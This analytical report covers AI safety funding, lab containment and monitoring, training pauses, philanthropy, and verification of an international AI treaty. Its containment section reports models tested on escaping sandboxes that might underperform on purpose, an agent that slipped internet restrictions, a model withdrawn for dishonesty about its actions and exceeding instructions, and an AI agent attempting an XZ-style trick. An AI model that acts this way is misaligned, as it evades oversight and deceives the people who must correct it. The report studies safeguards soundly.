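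In Dean and Larsen's example, a deliberate slowdown cuts capability work from about two-thirds of a company's compute to 20 percent, while customers' share rises to 51 percent. Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, that is much less than the cut in capability work but more than the 4 percent their example gives to research unrelated to capability. Auditors could therefore verify a large slowdown much more easily than a small increase in safety research.

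A compute minimum could also encourage waste, because companies could meet it by running huge experiments of little value. The most useful safety work may need a few good researchers and hardly any chips. Publishing the research would help because other scientists could judge whether it was worth doing, which is a good reason for the AI Futures Project to insist on transparency.

### Keeping models contained

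Some safety spending pays for engineering that keeps untested models from doing damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made this urgent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. During research, OpenAI can't yet be confident that a model is aligned, so it relies mainly on isolation. Models train in sandboxes, which are restricted software environments, without live internet access. Virtual machines separate each job from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster of chips. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a central halt, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds.

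OpenAI continuously tests this system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact other models they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a sensible test, but a model that wanted to escape later might not try its best during the exercise. Passing therefore shows that the barriers resisted the attempts the models made, but not necessarily the best attempts they could have made.

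Isolation becomes less useful once employees need a model for real work, because an agent can't do much without access to files or services. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators already write them. OpenAI admits that its own documents aren't yet as rigorous and treats full safety cases as a goal.

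OpenAI's monitors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the activity being monitored. For a company that spends billions on compute, monitoring could easily cost more than safety research.

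Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. A slower system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 urgent cases a week to people. Business Today, which reported these figures, gives no estimate of how many harmful actions the monitors missed. That estimate would be the best measure of how well the monitors work and would help to answer METR's doubts about them.

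Companies also have to protect a model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, and the developer can't get them back. Developers limit which employees can reach the files, require a second person to approve sensitive access, and restrict how much data can leave the computers that hold them. Restricting data transfer works because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reliably keep out the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would take government help. Halt systems, monitors and weight security protect the public as well as the company, but each developer builds its own.

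### The cost in time

The greatest cost of better safeguards may be delay. The table lists the main cases from the second half of 2026.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
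| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to research. Safety and alignment projects were the first to move to the new secure systems, so the pause didn't affect all work equally.

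The September pause began after an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Around the same time, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. Sam Altman described this as a normal business decision, since users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, commercial incentives favored safety in this case, as they tend to when customers can see the fault. OpenAI also planned to reuse the underlying model, so it didn't lose its whole investment.

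Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by immediate customer demand. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model until January to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. A month earlier, thezvi had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

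Leaving all of Anthropic's research chips idle for six weeks would cost about $1.7 billion at the second quarter's spending rate, nearly as much as a third of its research compute for half a year. The real cost is much lower because smaller experiments continue and the company can use the chips for other work. For the same reason, the delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and its competitors haven't agreed to wait.

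## Philanthropic money and programmes for resilience

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the safety work done outside AI companies and governments. METR and many of the other nonprofits that study frontier models rely on them. Until recently, they gave a few hundred million dollars a year. The rise of AI companies has since made several of these donors far richer, at least on paper, and they have now promised tens of billions.

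### Promised, approved and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made the best-known promise. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. The commitment had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced a plan to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That sum includes early spending towards the $25 billion, as Taylor explains in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, so the two figures can't be added together.

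Before 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had almost no record as a large donor. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two safety grants within that total: $1 million to a fund that has since disbanded and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million, nearly all of it to community organisations. By early December 2026, however, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

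Most of that money isn't for AI safety. The table shows the main sums the foundation announced during 2026.

| Programme | Sum, $ million |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 250 |
| AI resilience | more than 130 |
| Scientific data for health | more than 125 |
| First grants for curing diseases | 100 |
| Community organisations | 50 |

The jobs figure comes from The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, the data figure from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the communities figure from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Resilience gets about a fifth of the total, and AI model safety is one of the four subjects it covers. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation has not published a separate figure, and the resilience total dates from the programme's first few months.

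The foundation could afford much more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing, which valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Private foundations in the United States must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, but if the rule applied to it, it would have to give away about $8 billion a year. Nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, however, and it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

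Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor focused on AI safety in the narrow sense. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

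These are commitments, and many cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the largest promise and the least definite. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would place 5 percent of its shares in the fund, a stake worth about $87 billion at the company's first-day stock market value of about $1.75 trillion. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the plan was subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic hadn't yet said who would govern the fund or when it would start paying out money, so the $87 billion is best treated as a conditional pledge.

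The stake could grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above an undisclosed baseline. If the baseline were the first-day value, one such rise could take the holding from $87 billion to about $184 billion, because both the percentage held and the share price would be higher.

None of Anthropic's public benefit fund is reserved for safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers as possible uses. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the business because it considers the work commercially valuable too, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The fund might mostly pay to address AI's effects on jobs, which would be defensible but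 wouldn't build much safety infrastructure.

| Donor | Pledged | Approved or committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $25 billion, no deadline | $1 billion in eight months | several hundred million dollars |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | no long-term total | over $1 billion expected in 2026 | not stated |
| Anthropic's fund, all causes | shares worth about $87 billion | none announced | none announced |

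Smaller donors add a good deal. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders, and its estimates add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is shaky because it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a guess based on grants for all four resilience subjects, and $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, calculated by doubling half a year's growth. Some money is also counted twice because a few of the funders give to one another. Even so, donors' funding for safety has probably at least doubled in a year.

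Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow far larger. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That forecast covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If AI safety received 5% of that money, it would get $2 billion a year, more than all the donors in the digest together expect to give in 2026.

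### One total, two readings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology industry culture and a critic of warnings about AI doom, has spent years tracing this money. In her October 2026 map, she puts the total at $2.879 billion. A year earlier, her total was more than $1 billion, Fortune (2025) reported.

The map shows the cumulative total of grants made over many years to hundreds of groups, including research organisations, think tanks and campaigners for a moratorium on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These donors are Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

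The map's total includes only donors' grants, so it leaves out spending by AI companies on their own safety work and by government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A rough estimate from Anthropic's July data suggests the company alone may have spent $360 million on safety compute in six months. The total also covers many years, so it can't be compared with a single year's budget.

Critics see the total as evidence of a lobby. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The total is large by the standards of Washington policy groups, and it is 288 times the yearly budget of the US centre. A small circle of private donors has therefore had far more to spend on studying AI risk, and on telling the public about it, than the federal government's own testers. People who don't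 share those donors' views have reason to be concerned about that imbalance.

Supporters of the field compare the same figure with industry spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest that much in less than a day and a half.

Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they relate to different questions. One is about influence, which should be judged against what rival lobbies and public bodies spend on persuasion. The other is about whether the work is adequately funded, which depends on what it would achieve. To separate the two questions, grants for research would have to be shown separately from grants for advocacy on the map, and this would still be imperfect because some organisations do both. A large total also does not show that the public's distrust is manufactured, since people can dislike AI because of their jobs, their children or their electricity bills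 without having met anyone Moskovitz pays.

### Why alignment may not be enough

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, makes the case for it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it only part of the task. He says society will also need independent research, public infrastructure, coordination within industry and new fields of expertise.

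Zaremba argues from the history of other technologies. Cities burned until they had hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders for decades before people made it safe with insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and a national wiring code. No single inventor could have supplied all of this by making a better generator. Zaremba applies this reasoning to four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and protecting young people.

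Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models matched the cyber skills of closed ones within four to seven months. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic aligned every one of their models perfectly, a criminal could download an open model with similar cyber skills about half a year later. Better defences would help regardless of which model the criminal used.

The historical comparison is weaker for loss of control. Fires and electrocutions were local and frequent, so cities could learn from each one. That kind of resilience depends on people surviving the early accidents and remaining in charge of the repairs. It also took decades to build, as Zaremba acknowledges, and there may not be that much time with AI.

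The argument suits an AI developer, because if safety is a job for the whole of society, the company that creates a hazard can seem responsible for only part of it. Zaremba does say that model safety remains central, and the foundation is funding the other parts. Whether the argument lets the company avoid responsibility still depends on who pays in the end. A foundation funded by OpenAI shares is, in a loose sense, paying on the company's behalf, but it does so voluntarily and chooses the amount.

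The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that funding for resilience is small compared with investment in AI. This supports Zaremba's diagnosis but gives little indication of how much funding resilience should receive. The gap matters most where an inexpensive defence is known but not yet in place.

### Repairing the flaws that AI finds

Software repair is a good test of the argument because the shortage is visible and its cost can be estimated. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of those its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026, a review by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

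That percentage may understate how well maintainers are keeping up. Some reports were probably recent, and finders usually give maintainers about 90 days before publishing. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, or found that a report was wrong. But even a repair rate several times as high would leave most of the list unresolved.

For each report, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. A developer then writes a fix, checks that it doesn't break anything else and publishes a new version, which every hospital, bank and water company that uses the software has to install. Finding the flaw used to be the slow part, but a volunteer can now receive more model-generated reports in an afternoon than they can read in a month.

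The main shortage is the attention of people who know a program well enough to tell whether a repair is safe. Many of them maintain widely used software in their spare time. AI systems can already write many of the repairs. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, they found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Current models are much better at this.

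If each of the 4,866 reports takes 40 hours of skilled work, from confirming the flaw to releasing the fix, at $150 an hour, handling them all would cost roughly $29 million.

4,866 × 40 hours × $150 ≈ $29 million

The work would occupy about 120 people for a year and cost $29 million. If AI tools cut the time to 10 hours per flaw, it would take 30 people and cost about $7 million. Both sums are small for these donors, as the larger is less than 3 percent of what the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months. By RAND's method, the $29 million effort would break even if it prevented a single cyberattack costing that much.

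Open-source software is underfunded partly because nobody is responsible for paying to maintain it. Companies use it free of charge and assume that others are looking after it. In 2014 researchers discovered a severe flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, which protected a large share of the world's websites. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The damage made the need for funding obvious, and within weeks a group of large technology companies had pledged several million dollars for neglected software, and OpenSSL was able to hire.

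Money is also less useful when it pays bounties for finding more flaws. A maintainer needs paid time, a colleague who can share the work, and automated tests that quickly show whether a change has broken something. Relying on a lone maintainer is itself a security risk. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress until an exhausted maintainer accepted help from a stranger, who later inserted a back door. An AI agent tried a similar trick during the British institute's tests in July 2026.

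Donors could therefore pay existing maintainers, fund a pool of security engineers who move between projects, and help the organisations least able to install updates. Zaremba wants to concentrate on those organisations, because large companies can already buy their own protection. Alternatively, whoever finds a flaw could help pay to fix it. If Anthropic contributed $6,000 for every flaw it reported, the 4,866 reports would cost it about 0.5 percent of what it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Repairs would then keep pace with discovery without depending on a foundation's priorities.

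The backlog will return if discovery keeps speeding up, so a one-off grant would achieve little. A permanent staff would be more useful and should count as safety infrastructure.

### How much more the field could use

Research on frontier models draws on a very small profession compared with software repair. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 400 people worked full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. He put the number at about 1,100 in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The total grew by about 40 percent a year, and if that rate has continued, there would be around 1,500 people in 2026.

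Donors' budgets have grown much faster than that. The table shows how many people $1.8 billion a year could support at different costs per person, and how long the field would take to reach each size if it started at 1,100 people and grew 40 percent a year. The lowest cost is what the auditing institute AVERI planned to spend per employee.

| Yearly cost per person | People supported | Years of growth needed |
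|---|---|---|
| $460,000 | 3,900 | 3.8 |
| $1 million | 1,800 | 1.5 |
| $2 million | 900 | none |

The estimate is crude because some of the 1,100 people are paid by the AI companies they work for, and part of the $1.8 billion will be spent in later years. The table still shows that how much money the field can absorb depends heavily on the cost of each person's work. A policy analyst needs little equipment, while someone who trains models to study how they deceive may need more money for chips than for salary.

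Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Experienced researchers are particularly scarce. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months, can pay for more places quite easily, but each mentor can supervise only a few people. A new researcher also needs years of practice before leading a team. If donors increase spending faster than good researchers become available, they will raise salaries, fund weaker projects or both.

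Higher pay could bring more people into AI safety. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for salaries that compete for top talent, and its Project Tailwind is looking for founders, especially among the staff of AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Whether this enlarges the field depends on where the recruits come from. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Irving may well achieve more there, but when a donor helps a safety researcher move between safety organisations, the net gain is smaller than the grant suggests. Public bodies with pay ceilings will tend to lose researchers in this competition.

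Philanthropic money is also going toward recruiting people from other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million, enough to fund 20 people for a year at $500,000 each. The institute is a fairly cheap experiment, as nobody yet knows how much of AI safety a good mathematician can help with.

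Money can also replace some labour. AI models do a growing part of AI research, and in the July week that Anthropic measured, safety made up about twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of research overall. A nonprofit with a large computing budget could run many more experiments with the same staff. People would still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, which is difficult when the model doing the work is the kind of system under study.

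The limited supply of AI safety researchers hardly constrains much of the work on resilience. For example, $1 billion would buy reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers at $50 each, and manufacturing them requires no experts on deceptive models. Software repair, air cleaning and outbreak detection need engineers, builders and nurses, of whom there are millions. Donors worried about wasting money on an overcrowded research field could do a lot by funding resilience.

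Donors are also short of staff. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, or one for every $14 million it expects to commit in 2026. The bulletin lists two at the OpenAI Foundation, or one for every $125 million, based on a rough estimate of the foundation's giving. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after first speaking to him. Fast approval is valuable if the danger is close, since new organisations need time to hire whatever the size of their grants, but it also gives grantmakers fewer chances to notice a bad idea.

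Too much money may do the most damage in politics. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of them committed to similar tactics. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act, prominent safety groups rejected it because it would have overridden many state laws, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the draft deserved more consideration, and fears that new donors will give heavily to the same few groups and provoke a backlash. He would rather they first built organisations with different views. The later bills left stronger state laws in place, which suggests that the groups' refusal to accept the draft may have worked. His concern about concentration is still valid, because a movement with one strategy has no alternative if that strategy fails.

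These limits are a reason to increase funding steadily rather than pause. Doubling research budgets each year would already outpace the growth in the number of people who can do the research, while spending on physical protection and software repair could rise several times faster.

### Donors with a stake in AI

Much of this money exists because AI companies are valuable. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's most important donors, were both early investors in Anthropic. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who are speeding up the industry while funding research on its effects. The next group of donors will include employees of the companies that safety groups examine.

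This creates two risks. The more obvious one is that if AI companies lost most of their value, safety groups could lose their funding at the same time. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely a fall of about 80 percent within two years is. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would shrink Anthropic's planned fund from $87 billion to $17 billion.

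The field lost a major funder when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed about $160 million by that September. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some organisations later had to return money they had already received.

Another commenter suggested to Chen that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if one happened. That is plausible if the crash comes from AI progress stalling, but much less plausible if investors panic while the models keep improving, or if a government severely damages one company and its rivals continue.

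The other risk is that funders influence the organisations they support. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, objects that Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' safety practices. The article concedes that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, and it offers no evidence that he has interfered. It complains that no rule requires SaferAI to disclose the connection. That complaint seems fair, and SaferAI could disclose the connection at no cost.

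As with the Alignment Project, a donor may influence applicants without interfering. A group that hopes for a grant from the OpenAI Foundation may hesitate to call for a law that would halve the value of OpenAI's shares. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI said its money for the Alignment Project would not influence which research was selected. Having a separate body make the selection is a real protection. Anthropic's fund would have less of this protection because the company plans to own the fund outright.

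Defenders of philanthropic funding usually argue, correctly, that these donors understand the danger and that nobody else has offered comparable sums. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, sent its chief scientist to help investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. No government had funded a similar capacity.

A donor could remove both risks by selling the shares, endowing an organisation with the proceeds and giving up any further say. At a 4 percent return, a $500 million endowment would provide $20 million a year indefinitely, roughly enough for 20 embedded evaluators at one company. The $500 million is 0.3 percent of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025.

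## Checking an international agreement to limit AI

Safety work in one country offers little protection if a rival country keeps building more dangerous models. Governments could agree to limit AI, but each would gain by cheating while the other complied, so each needs a way to check on the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, concludes that states' ability to reach such agreements may depend on their ability to verify them. The inspectors and equipment would take years to prepare, so a government that waits until it wants a treaty may be unable to enforce one.

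### What the draft agreement would limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

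The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council where each would have a veto. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. The main limits would apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
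| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers had already passed the main limit when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either would let developers train more capable models with fewer chips.

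### The register and the declared sites

The treaty would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these groups, listing the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

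New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. China's chip industry complicates this, but a secret factory for frontier chips would be very hard to build today.

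Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 60,000 groups of 16 chips. A chip register also shows rivals how much computing power a country has and where it is, including at military and intelligence sites.

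*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that enforcing export controls, by checking where exported chips end up, could test verification methods for a later treaty.

Every group of chips on the register would have to be in a declared data centre. Large centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could find the largest sites within weeks, but making room for everyone else's chips would take longer. Having fewer sites makes the chips easier to count and, if necessary, to switch off, but it also makes them easier for an enemy to target.

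### What inspectors can see

Inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps. The draft would fill those gaps by giving inspectors continuous access at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

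Inspectors can count chips and examine cables, but they can't tell by looking at a chip what it is calculating. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would therefore examine the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The draft agreement would forbid inspectors from taking away storage devices or data, but they could still remember ideas they had seen there.

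A country that suspected another of having an undeclared site could request a "challenge inspection." The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would make the draft agreement much stronger, though the two governments might then refuse to sign it.

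### Meters, networks and chips that keep records

Instruments could do some of the inspectors' work. Power meters can show when chips are busy and may reveal what kind of computation they are running. Training has usually required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them.

This distinction is becoming less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Someone trying to cheat could also change the pattern of power use to make training look like permitted work.

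*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the individual chips. The method would produce evidence about how a declared site uses its chips, but it isn't meant to find undeclared sites. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.

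The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests protecting a site's secrets by having a trusted AI system examine them. The system would report only whether the site had broken the agreement, then erase its memory. Each country would first have to be convinced that the other hadn't tampered with the system, which is itself a difficult verification problem.

The most convenient solution would be chips that securely record their own use. Most chips now in service can't do this securely enough to prevent tampering by a government that controls the building. Based on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready within months. Retrofitting older chips might take another year or two, if inspectors knew where they were. The draft also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely. That would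 make enforcement easier, but anyone who stole the codes could shut down another country's AI services.

### Looking for hidden sites

These instruments work only at known sites, so intelligence agencies would have to look for unknown ones. Satellites are the easiest tool to use because agencies don't need the other country's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for analysing satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

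The main clue to a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling plants that look unusually large for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records could reveal some smaller sites, but only if the power company cooperates. A government determined to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

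People may notice violations that satellites miss. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and it would let US and Chinese officials interview AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have a research staff of about 5,000, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. A small secret team would still be hard to find, and a country that shares intelligence about a hidden site may reveal how it obtained that intelligence.

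### How small a hidden site could matter

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If it averages half of that speed, the time needed to reach the 10²⁴ limit is

time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds

This is about 11,600 chip-days. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take and compares the draft's limit with the 10²⁷ FLOP allowed under two other proposals.

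| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

With newer chips, the site could be even smaller. One Nvidia GB200 cabinet holds 72 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and would exceed the draft's limit in about nine weeks. Such a cabinet costs a little over $3 million, according to IFP.

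The limit on further training is even weaker. Sixteen H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The technical body would have to lower the chip threshold or accept that it couldn't enforce this limit.

A model trained past the limit wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much computation as the limit allows. The greater danger is a hidden site that runs for a long time. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times what DeepSeek-V3 needed, and the building housing them would probably go unnoticed in satellite images.

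A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to enforce. A site with 10,000 chips would need three years to reach it, which would give satellites and informants a reasonable chance of detecting the site. But the limit would also allow much more capable models, and Scher and colleagues think one of those might be impossible to control.

### Why the time to respond may shrink

Finding a hidden site helps only if the other country still has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused work on more capable AI, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up.

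In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later can therefore work faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the gap between the countries' AI models hasn't changed.

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating but cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Gan expresses this as

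ξ / w ≤ m ≤ G / η

Here m is the rate per month at which monitoring would detect cheating, and w is the number of months in which a response is still useful. ξ measures the temptation to cheat, G is what a country gains from cooperation, and η is the cost of monitoring. In the main example, ξ is 0.383, G is 1.5 and η is 27, so w must be at least 0.383 × 27 / 1.5, or 6.9 months. It drops below that after 18.9 months.

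| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
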